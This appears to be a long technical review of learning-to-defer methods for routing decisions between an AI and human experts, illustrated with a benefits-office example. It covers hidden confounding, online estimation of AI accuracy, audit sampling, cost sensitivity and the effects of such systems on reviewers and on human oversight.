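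$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\;\leq\;\frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))}\;\leq\;\Lambda .$$

$\Lambda=1$ means there is no hidden confounding. In the example, the doctor treats half of all patients, so the overall odds of treatment are 1. The odds are 4 for sturdy patients and 1/4 for frail ones, so the true $\Lambda$ is 4.

This limits what could have happened to the untreated patients under treatment. Among the treated, 80% recovered and 20% didn't. With $\Lambda=4$, each outcome would have been at most four times rarer among the untreated had they been treated, so between 20% and 95% of them would have recovered. Averaging this range with the treated half's 80% gives a recovery rate between 50% and 87.5% if everyone is treated. The same steps give 40% to 77.5% if no one is treated. The true rates, 65% and 70%, lie inside these ranges.

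A simple rule then defers whenever the ranges don't show which action is better. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) uses this rule, with ranges that also widen when few past patients resemble the new one. *B-Learner* (2023) introduces another way to estimate the ranges and applies the same rule. Here the ranges overlap, so the rule sends the patients to the doctor. But it would do so even if she chose treatments badly, because it doesn't take into account how well she did.

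Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, add that comparison. Their method, CARED, works as follows:

1. It estimates the upper bound $\hat Y^+(x,a)$ and the lower bound $\hat Y^-(x,a)$ on the average outcome of each action $a$, for a chosen $\Lambda$. The researchers use the B-Learner for this.
2. It sets the cost of an action at the best the other action could do minus the worst this one could do, $\hat Y^+(x,1-a)-\hat Y^-(x,a)$.
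3. It sets the cost of deferring past case $i$ at the worst the other action could have done minus the outcome that the human's action actually had, $\hat Y^-(x_i,1-a_i)-y_i$. An "optimistic" version, which trusts the model more and defers less, uses the upper bound instead.
4. It trains a network to choose between the two actions and deferral, using the surrogate loss from Mozannar and Sontag with these costs in place of correct labels.

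For the patients above, the cost of treating is $77.5-50=27.5$ and the cost of not treating is $87.5-40=47.5$. The average cost of deferring is $40-80=-40$ for the patients the doctor treated and $50-64=-14$ for the others, or $-27$ overall. CARED therefore defers, and 72% of patients recover.

Ghoummaid and Shalit prove that the least costly choice is at least as good as both the human's and the simple rule's, provided the bounds contain both of the patient's possible outcomes. This condition is hard to meet because the bounds apply to averages, while a single patient either recovers or doesn't. In the example, neither 0% nor 100% lies between 50% and 87.5%, so the guarantee doesn't apply, even though the method makes the right choice.

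The researchers tested CARED on artificial data with strong hidden confounding and on records of premature babies from a trial of intensive child care and home visits. For the second test, they simulated the outcomes, hid one factor from the model and made the expert perfect for the 59% of babies whose mothers had worked during pregnancy. CARED did best when it deferred about 60% of cases, which suggests that it learned where the expert was strong. On both datasets, it beat the expert at every assumed $\Lambda$. Two earlier methods, which reweight past cases, beat the expert only when the assumed $\Lambda$ was near the true value.

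### A disagreement over the deferral cost

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, object that CARED's deferral cost includes the outcome of a single case, which depends partly on luck. In their example, the ranges are 5 to 15 for one action and 8 to 18 for the other, and the expert chose the second. The deferral cost is −12 if the outcome was 17 and −4 if it was 9.

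The objection matters most when data are scarce, because luck averages out over many similar cases. It doesn't change the decision in the illustration, where CARED defers after either outcome because the two actions cost 13 and 7.

Their alternative, CTLD, uses only the ranges. It sets the target probability of deferral to the length of the overlap divided by the total length the two ranges cover, which is $7/13=0.54$ here. It then calculates target probabilities for the two actions from the midpoints of the ranges, making them more even when the ranges are wide, which gives 0.39 and 0.61. A network learns to reproduce these targets, and CTLD chooses the option with the highest probability. Here it takes the second action, although the overlap makes up more than half of the total range.

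The larger of the two action probabilities is always at least 0.5, so CTLD never defers when the overlap is below 0.5. The table shows how large the assumed $\Lambda$ must be before each rule sends the 100 patients above to the doctor, if the ranges are estimated perfectly.

| Rule | Defers from a $\Lambda$ of about |
|---|---|
| CARED, standard version | 1.4 |
| Defer if the ranges overlap | 1.8 |
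| CARED, optimistic version | 2.4 |
| CTLD | 4.5 |

At the true value of 4, CTLD treats everyone and 65% recover, compared with 72% under the other three rules, which defer. CTLD also never compares the doctor's results with its own, so it can't learn that she is good at choosing.

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, however, CTLD did best. On the data about premature babies, it had a higher average outcome than nearly all the other learned policies and deferred less than a third as often as CARED. On the artificial data, they report that CARED got significantly worse when the assumed $\Lambda$ was far from the true value. Ghoummaid and Shalit had reported the opposite for nearly the same experiment. Each team's method did best in that team's own tests, so these results don't show which is more robust. A hospital could test both methods on simulated data that resembles its own records.

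Both methods need a value for $\Lambda$, which can't be estimated from the records. One approach is to drop a recorded factor, such as age, and measure how much the odds of treatment change. If staff think the hidden fact matters about as much as age, that change is a reasonable guess. Ghoummaid and Shalit also suggest tuning $\Lambda$ until the system defers as many cases as the staff can handle, but a hospital would then be assuming weak confounding just because it is short of doctors. Adding a penalty for the doctor's time to CARED's deferral cost isn't a full solution either, because the penalty would have too little influence. CARED's costs come from best and worst cases, which exaggerate the gap between acting and deferring.

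Both methods also assume that the people in the records will decide the deferred cases, and that they will decide them as they did before. A new doctor has no past outcomes, and experienced doctors may change their habits once they see only the cases the AI defers.

### Too few checked cases

Even perfectly random records may hold too few cases. To estimate an error rate of about $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, an office needs

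$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

cases with a known correct decision. For an error rate near 10% and a margin of 3 points, that is about 384. Ten reviewers and three types of claim would need about 11,500. If checking one claim takes 30 minutes, this is as much time as the benefits office spends on review in 288 days.

The precision needed depends on the decision. About 35 checked claims would be enough to learn whether caseworkers beat the AI on type B, where the gap is 10 points. Learning whether type B deserves priority over type C takes about 2,200, because the order reverses if the human error rate is 11.25% instead of 10%, a difference of 1.25 points. The office can put less effort into such close calls, since a small mistake there does little harm. If the true rate were 11.5%, putting type B first would lose 64 a day out of 2,100.

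Pooling reduces the number of cases needed from each person by letting colleagues' records inform each estimate. Suppose one caseworker made 4 errors on 20 checked type C claims, while the team's error rate is 5%. The office could treat the team's rate as if it were 60 further claims of hers, which makes her estimate $(4+3)/80=8.75\%$ instead of 20%. This adjustment is sensible because, if ten caseworkers each had a 5% error rate and 20 checked claims, there would be about a 15% chance that at least one of them made 4 or more errors by bad luck. But if 20% is her real rate, her reviews save 0.50 a minute, and the pooled estimate puts the saving at 1.44. Pooling hides the people who differ most from the rest, including a specialist who is unusually good at one type of claim.

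DeCCaF's shared model also pools the analysts' records. Gao and colleagues use a shared model too, but they note that separate models may work better when people's decisions follow very different patterns.

Other methods fill in the human answers that the records lack. They train a model on the cases a person reviewed, use it to predict her answers on the others, and then train the deferral policy on both the real and the predicted answers. Mozannar and Sontag suggested such a scheme. Leitão and colleagues reply that it fails when the reviewed cases differ from the rest. In last year's type B records, a model that doesn't distinguish hard claims from easy ones would predict a 14% human error rate on the claims the AI kept. Because the AI's error rate on those claims is 12%, the policy would leave them all with the AI even when caseworkers were idle, although the true human error rate would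 be 6%. Predicted answers also add no new evidence about the person, so 10,000 predictions from a model trained on 100 real reviews are no more certain than those 100 reviews allow.

### Which objections from 2022 still stand

Missing answers are one of seven objections that Leitão and colleagues raise. Later research has dealt with some of them better than others.

| Objection | Later work | Answered? |
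|---|---|---|
| Training needs a human answer for every case | DeCCaF learns from the cases that analysts reviewed | Partly: its test assigned them at random |
| Joint training leaves the AI weak on cases it usually defers | Narasimhan and colleagues add deferral to a finished model | Yes |
| Teams need every expert's answer to every case | DeCCaF and Gao and colleagues need one person's answer | Mostly |
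| Methods ignore limited staff time | DeCCaF's assigner and the queueing rules | Yes, in simulations |
| Outcomes are missing for some decisions | Gao and colleagues learn from rewards | Partly |
| Many methods ignore fairness | Charusaie and Samadi add limits on error rates | Partly: checking a limit needs outcomes for every group |
| People and cases change over time | Mou and colleagues follow expert drift | Partly |

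DeCCaF meets so many of the objections because Leitão later helped to develop it. Most of the progress has been in designing policies. The objections about data are harder to meet, because DeCCaF relies on random assignment and Gao and colleagues rely on recorded reasons, and an office has to arrange for both before it collects its records.

### What time logs measure

Review times affect a policy with limited capacity as much as error rates do, but the critique doesn't discuss them. Most systems log how long a claim was open on someone's screen. Suppose a caseworker spends 4 minutes on each of nine type B claims and leaves a tenth open for an hour over lunch. The average is then 9.6 minutes, so type B seems to save only 1.04 a minute, and the office would wrongly put type C first.

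Logged times may include time not spent on review if claims stay open across breaks or two claims are open at once. The median of 4 minutes is not raised by a lunch break logged as review time, but it is also not raised by a claim that really took an hour. If one claim in ten takes an hour and the rest take 4 minutes, 100 claims take 960 minutes, but a plan based on the median allows for only 400. It is safer to observe a sample of reviews, or to let caseworkers mark interruptions, and to check that the logged minutes add up to roughly the hours worked.

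Past review times also depend on workload. If reviewers spend fewer minutes per claim whenever the backlog grows, the logged times come from hurried work. In the earlier example, a type B review had a human error rate of 10% at five minutes and 12% at three. An office that used the three-minute time from its busy months and the 10% error rate from a careful audit would expect to save 3,050 a day but would actually save 2,650. Times and error rates should therefore come from the same reviews.

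A new deferral policy also changes the mix of claims that people handle. If hard type B claims take 7 minutes and easy ones take 3, the average is 5 when the two are equally common. A policy that defers only the 100 hard claims needs 700 minutes for them, not the 500 estimated from the average.

The harm of waiting is even harder to estimate because staff usually take urgent claims first, so the records may show that the claimants who waited least had the worst outcomes. A fairer comparison is between similar claims, some of which waited longer for an unrelated reason, such as arriving just before a public holiday.

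## Learning from live decisions and checking the policy

Once the benefits office starts using a deferral policy, it gets new records every day, but it learns whether the AI's draft decision was right only when a caseworker reviews the claim. Nobody checks the claims the AI keeps. Reviewing more claims would show the office more about how well the AI is doing, but it would also take some of the time the policy is meant to save.

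*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, whose queue model gave the thresholds for busy and idle reviewers, also studies how to learn the AI's accuracy when the right answers are available only for deferred questions, and only after an expert gets to them.

### How a plain average goes wrong

In that model, with the cost settings used earlier and an empty queue, the system should defer an answer if the AI's chance of being right is below 69.4%. Suppose that answers at a certain confidence level are right only half the time, and that the system estimates this rate from the average of completed reviews. The first answer reviewed has a 50% chance of being right. If it is, the average is 100%, the system stops deferring answers at that level, and no further review can correct the estimate. Each later answer at that level then has an expected error cost of 0.50, while the cost of deferring it might have been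 as low as 0.31.

A run of bad luck does less damage because, if the average is too low, the system keeps deferring and the new reviews raise it again.

In the paper's experiments, the plain-average method's results depended heavily on luck. Regret is the extra penalty compared with an ideal policy that knows the AI's accuracy from the start and faces the same queue, where a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. The researchers ran the method 100 times on 100,000 questions, with a small language model answering competition mathematics questions. Depending on the run, it deferred between 15% and 31% of the questions, and its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. The runs that deferred less tended to have more regret.

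### Deferring on a cautious estimate

The paper's algorithm, KL-PBD, replaces the average with a low estimate that rises as evidence accumulates. For each new question it does the following:

1. It collects the reviews that experts have completed since the last question and records whether the AI's answer was right. Questions still in the queue don't count.
2. For each confidence level, it updates the number of completed reviews $n$ and the share of correct answers $\hat h$.
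3. It calculates a lower confidence bound on the AI's accuracy at each level. A level with no completed reviews has a bound of zero.
4. It treats these bounds as the true accuracies and works out the deferral threshold for the current queue length.
5. It defers the question if the bound for its confidence level is below the threshold and the queue has room.

The lower bound is the smallest accuracy $q$ that satisfies

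$$n\left[\hat h\log\frac{\hat h}{q}+(1-\hat h)\log\frac{1-\hat h}{1-q}\right]\;\leq\;\log T+\log\log T,$$

where $T$ is the total number of rounds. The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives the algorithm the first two letters of its name. It measures how poorly an accuracy of $q$ would explain the observed share $\hat h$. With 100,000 rounds and 90% of reviewed answers correct, the bound is 34% after 20 reviews, 75% after 200 and 86% after 2,000.

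A single lucky review now has almost no effect. The bound passes 69.4% only after 39 correct answers in a row, or after about 115 reviews if 90% of the answers are right.

The caution can also cause the opposite mistake, where the algorithm keeps a question that the ideal policy would defer. Because the bounds understate the AI's accuracy, the algorithm overestimates how many questions it will defer later, and therefore the harm of filling the queue now.

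The paper proves two guarantees about regret. If the AI's accuracy at every confidence level is clearly above or below the thresholds, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so each doubling of the questions adds about the same amount. It is also proportional to the number of confidence levels and larger when accuracies lie close to a threshold. In the worst case, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions produce about twice the regret. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better in general.

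A system with low regret can still make many errors. The ideal policy it is compared with uses the same confidence levels, so if these barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, that policy will make many mistakes too.

### Results on three sets of questions

The researchers tested KL-PBD on GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (harder mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical multiple choice). The main tests used two Qwen3 language models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. The table gives the average regret after 100,000 questions.

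| | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Plain average | Agreement taken as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B model | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 |
| GSM8K, 0.6B model | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 |
| NuminaMath, 4B model | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 |
| NuminaMath, 0.6B model | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 |
| MedMCQA, 4B model | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 |
| MedMCQA, 0.6B model | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 |

The last column shows a policy that learns nothing and treats agreement as accuracy, so it assumes that an answer with 80% agreement is right 80% of the time. This assumption is very inaccurate on MedMCQA, where accuracy hardly varied with agreement below 100%. Even when all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one. The policy's regret was 20 to 65 times that of KL-PBD+ and 14 to 26 times that of KL-PBD.

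Agreement was a much better guide on the mathematics questions, where the policy that learned nothing beat KL-PBD in two of the four tests. This happened because KL-PBD used reviews to learn what the agreement score already showed. The non-learning policy's lead shrinks over time, since its regret grows in proportion to the number of questions. An office with a well-tested confidence score may gain little from KL-PBD in the first few months.

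KL-PBD+ was best in every row. Its margin of caution depends on the ratio of cases seen to cases reviewed at a level. With 1,000 cases seen and 100 reviewed, of which 90% were correct, its lower bound is 82%, while KL-PBD's is 68%. The margin widens again as the AI keeps more cases at that level, so reviews eventually resume.

The model assumes that experts are always right, but in the benefits office a caseworker errs on 10% of type B claims and the AI on 20%. If their mistakes are independent and a claim can only be granted or refused, the caseworker and the AI agree on $0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.1=74\%$ of these claims. An office that treated the caseworkers' answers as correct would put the AI's accuracy at 74% instead of 80%, and would defer too much. If caseworkers tended to make the same mistakes as the AI, the AI would look more accurate than it is.

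The model also assumes that the AI's accuracy never changes. Once KL-PBD's bound for a level passes the highest threshold, the algorithm never defers that level again, so it can't detect a later decline.

### Learning about several people at once

KL-PBD learns only about the AI, while *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* covers a team of people and models whose abilities are all unknown. Each agent has a target share of the work. For each case, the system estimates each agent's chance of being right, subtracts a penalty if the agent is ahead of its target, and assigns the case to the agent with the highest score.

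Suppose a caseworker's target is 10% of claims and the AI's is 90%. With the paper's setting, each claim sent to the caseworker lowers her score by 45 percentage points, and each claim sent to the AI restores 5. The penalty acts as a changing estimate of the shadow price of her time.

Every agent with a target above zero keeps receiving cases, so the targets also prevent an unlucky start from excluding an agent for good, as can happen with the plain average. In the experiments, simply using the current best estimates worked about as well as Thompson sampling, a standard method that adds deliberate exploration.

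The researchers tested pairs of agents, including one human annotator with an image classifier, and their method made fewer errors than random assignment that split the cases in the same proportions. Learning during use still added errors. On tissue images from a hospital that neither of two classifiers had trained on, the error rate was about 23% when each classifier handled half the images, compared with 16% for an optimistic benchmark that learned the classifiers' abilities from the test images and had no workload limits. The paper's mathematical guarantee is too loose to be very informative about these tests, because at the setting used it allows a loss of half a correct answer per case.

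Unlike KL-PBD, this method learns the correct answer right after every decision, including those the AI makes. That would suit forecasting tomorrow's demand, where the outcome becomes known no matter who made the prediction. In the benefits office, the method would learn nothing from the claims the AI decides unless someone checked some of them.

### When the human is learning too

Caseworkers will also change how they work once the system is running. In *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) analyse a human and a machine that learn at the same time. In each round, the machine makes a recommendation based on its own information. The human decides using that recommendation and her private information, and both see the result.

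The machine can't work out what the human would have done with a different recommendation, so in the worst case it has to try each of its possible policies in turn. Going from 10 policies to 1,000 would then require 100 times as many cases to guarantee the same average loss. If the two partners shared all their information and knew each other's options, and the human followed a fixed rule, it would require only three times as many.

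Learning becomes efficient again if the machine has only a few possible recommendations and the advantage of one of its policies over another is the same whatever policy the human follows. Bordt and von Luxburg show that the second condition holds when a fixed rule assigns each case to either the human or the machine, or when one of them doesn't learn. Standard learning to defer meets both conditions, because the machine can only name a label or defer, and the human doesn't learn. This gives an office a reason to keep the AI's messages simple and to change one thing at a time, for example by leaving the rejector unchanged while caseworkers get used to new software.

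The model assumes that the result of every decision is revealed and that partners are perfectly rational, conditions that most offices don't meet. Bordt and von Luxburg also point out that live experiments are often unacceptable in medicine. Developers usually prepare a few candidate systems from old data and compare them in a controlled study, and the paper shows that this approach is close to the best possible without further assumptions about the problem.

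### Comparing total costs

A new policy should at least beat the simple alternatives. The table compares the benefits office's plans using the original figures, which count a wrong decision as 100 and an opened medical file as 4.

| | Minutes of review | Wrong decisions a day | Exposure cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 84 | 0 | 8,400 |
| Review the claims where the AI is least sure | 1,200 | 59 | 400 | 6,300 |
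| Rank by saving per minute | 1,192 | 60 | 64 | 6,064 |
| Ask about the file first | 1,200 | 47.2 | 400 | 5,120 |
| Humans alone | 2,200 plus all of type A | 53 | 400 | 5,700 |

The second row shows a plain confidence threshold, which sends all the type C claims to caseworkers. It saves 90% as much as ranking claims by saving per minute, and it needs no estimate of human accuracy. An office that compared its new policy only with the AI alone would find a saving of 2,336, without seeing that a much simpler rule would have saved 2,100.

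The comparison also has to hold review time equal. Humans alone cost less than ranking claims by saving per minute, but they need at least a thousand more minutes, not counting the time for the 700 type A claims.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* explains that a confidence threshold is optimal if the cases where the AI is least confident are also those where the second decider has the largest advantage. It can fail if the second decider is a specialist who does well only on certain cases, or if new cases differ from the training data and the AI's confidence becomes unreliable.

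### Reviewing a random sample

The total cost includes the AI's errors on claims it kept, which ordinary reviews never catch. The office should therefore keep checking a small random sample of claims after launch, regardless of how the policy routes them.

Suppose the office fully investigates four random type A claims a day, at 30 minutes each. Under the ranking by saving per minute, it would have spent these 120 minutes on ten type C reviews and saved 210.

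Suppose the application form changes and the AI's error rate on type A rises from 2% to 10%. The AI makes 56 more wrong decisions a day, at a cost of 5,600, and the policy still keeps every type A claim. In ten working days the sample covers 40 claims. If the office investigates whenever it finds three or more errors among the 40, it has a 78% chance of noticing the change in that time. If the error rate stays at 2%, the chance of a false alarm is about 5%.

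The investigator shouldn't see the AI's decision beforehand, in case it influences the result. The sample should also include claims that caseworkers decided, so that the office can measure their errors and the AI's by the same standard.

### How wrong a price can be

The prices in a policy are rough, so the office should find out how far each can be wrong before the routing changes. For example, the plan to ask about the medical file first saves 3.52 a minute on type C claims, while type B reviews save 2.00. The plan's order stays the same until the first figure falls below the second. The table varies one number at a time.

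| | Estimate | The order holds |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure cost of a file, in wrong decisions | 0.04 | up to 0.128 |
| Minutes to answer the question | 1 | up to 5.4 |
| Share of type C files that contradict the form | 40% | down to 16% |
| Caseworkers' error rate on those claims | 5% | up to 27% |

Only the ratio of the exposure cost to the error cost matters here, so the office doesn't have to express either in money. It needs to decide whether opening a file is an eighth as bad as a wrong decision.

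Suppose claimants' representatives persuade the office that the true exposure cost is 20, a fifth of the cost of a wrong decision. The existing plan would then save 1,680 a day. Reviewing all the type B claims first, and using the remaining time to ask about 34 type C files, would save about 2,150. The difference of about 470 a day is enough to justify settling what the exposure cost is.

Several small mistakes can together have the same effect. An exposure cost of 8 is within its own range, and so is a rate of only 25% of files contradicting the form. But if both are true, 100 questions and 25 reviews save 725 in 400 minutes, or 1.81 a minute, and type B should come first.

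The plan that ranks by saving per minute is much more sensitive to review time. Its order reverses if a type B review takes 5.7 minutes instead of 5. If two plans have similar savings, an office should prefer the one whose order is harder to reverse.

### Trying the policy on real reviewers

All of these calculations use error rates from people's ordinary work, but people may decide differently when a system sends them only certain cases. Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested whether they do in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Participants judged whether an animal was present, which can be difficult when the animal is far away or camouflaged.

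Each participant judged 80 images that the AI had deferred, 20 under each of four conditions. The screen showed the AI's deferral, its prediction, both, or neither. People were most accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction.

The predictions didn't help partly because the researchers selected images so that the AI was right on half of those it labelled "animal" and half of those it labelled "no animal". Its predictions therefore contained no useful information, and a participant who followed them could only do as well as chance. In a real office, the AI's predictions on deferred cases may be more useful.

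Telling people about a deferral can also do harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, a study of clinicians, used an AI that gave predictions for some conditions and withheld them for others.

In this 2025 study, withholding unreliable predictions undid part of the damage caused by wrong advice. But clinicians missed more conditions than they did without AI, and so undertreated patients. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not indicate whether the condition was present or absent.

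The mix of deferred cases also matters. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first showed in *Too Much of the Same* that deferral methods tend to send people a disproportionate share of whichever class was rare in training. In a set of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. Three standard methods, each deferring a tenth of all cases, deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed-lung cases.

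The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxies each as smooth or not smooth. Some people received a balanced set and others a set dominated by one class. People with a heavily one-sided set were less accurate on the common class, whichever class that was. In baggage screening, by contrast, people tend to miss the rare dangerous item. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers after giving the same answer many times, as students do in a multiple-choice exam when the answer is always "B". They describe the analysis behind this explanation as exploratory.

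Pesenti and colleagues cite an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people felt more capable and more satisfied when working on cases an AI had deferred than on randomly chosen cases.

Before launch, the benefits office could have two groups of caseworkers review the same claims, with one group seeing them among ordinary claims and the other seeing them only among deferred claims. It could also vary whether it tells caseworkers on screen that a claim was deferred. The office should record review times and both kinds of error, since extra misses like the clinicians' might not show up in overall accuracy. If most deferred claims should end in refusal, the office could test whether telling caseworkers this in advance prevents the doubts that Pesenti and colleagues describe or makes caseworkers refuse too readily.

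A small trial can answer the main question. Caseworkers' error rate on the contradicted type C claims would have to rise from 5% to 27% before the order of the plan changed, and a few dozen claims in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large.

### What the policy can do to reviewers

Mou and colleagues want the records of each person's mistakes to be used only for the deferral decision, so that employers can't use them to monitor individual workers. An office could deny managers access to the records, delete individual results once it has updated the estimates, and let each caseworker see and dispute her own records.

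Relying on the plain average can also wrongly exclude people. Suppose a caseworker's true error rate on type B claims is 10%, but 3 of her first 10 checked claims are wrong. Her recorded error rate of 30% is worse than the AI's 20%, so the policy stops sending her type B claims and her record never improves. The chance of at least 3 errors in 10 is 7%, so in a team of 20 equally good caseworkers, one or two would probably lose this work through bad luck. Instead of the cautious estimate it uses for the AI, the policy should use the highest error-free rate that her record plausibly supports, and keep sending her some claims until the evidence against her is strong.

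When a policy rates people as unreliable, it gives more decisions to the AI. Mou and colleagues point out that this reduces human oversight just when the AI may be wrong too, and they say experts should be able to override the system. In the benefits office, a caseworker should be able to take back a claim the AI has kept. Reserving a minimum share of claims for human review would also prevent the policy from gradually removing people altogether. The random sample should include overridden claims, so the office learns whether the caseworker or the policy was right.
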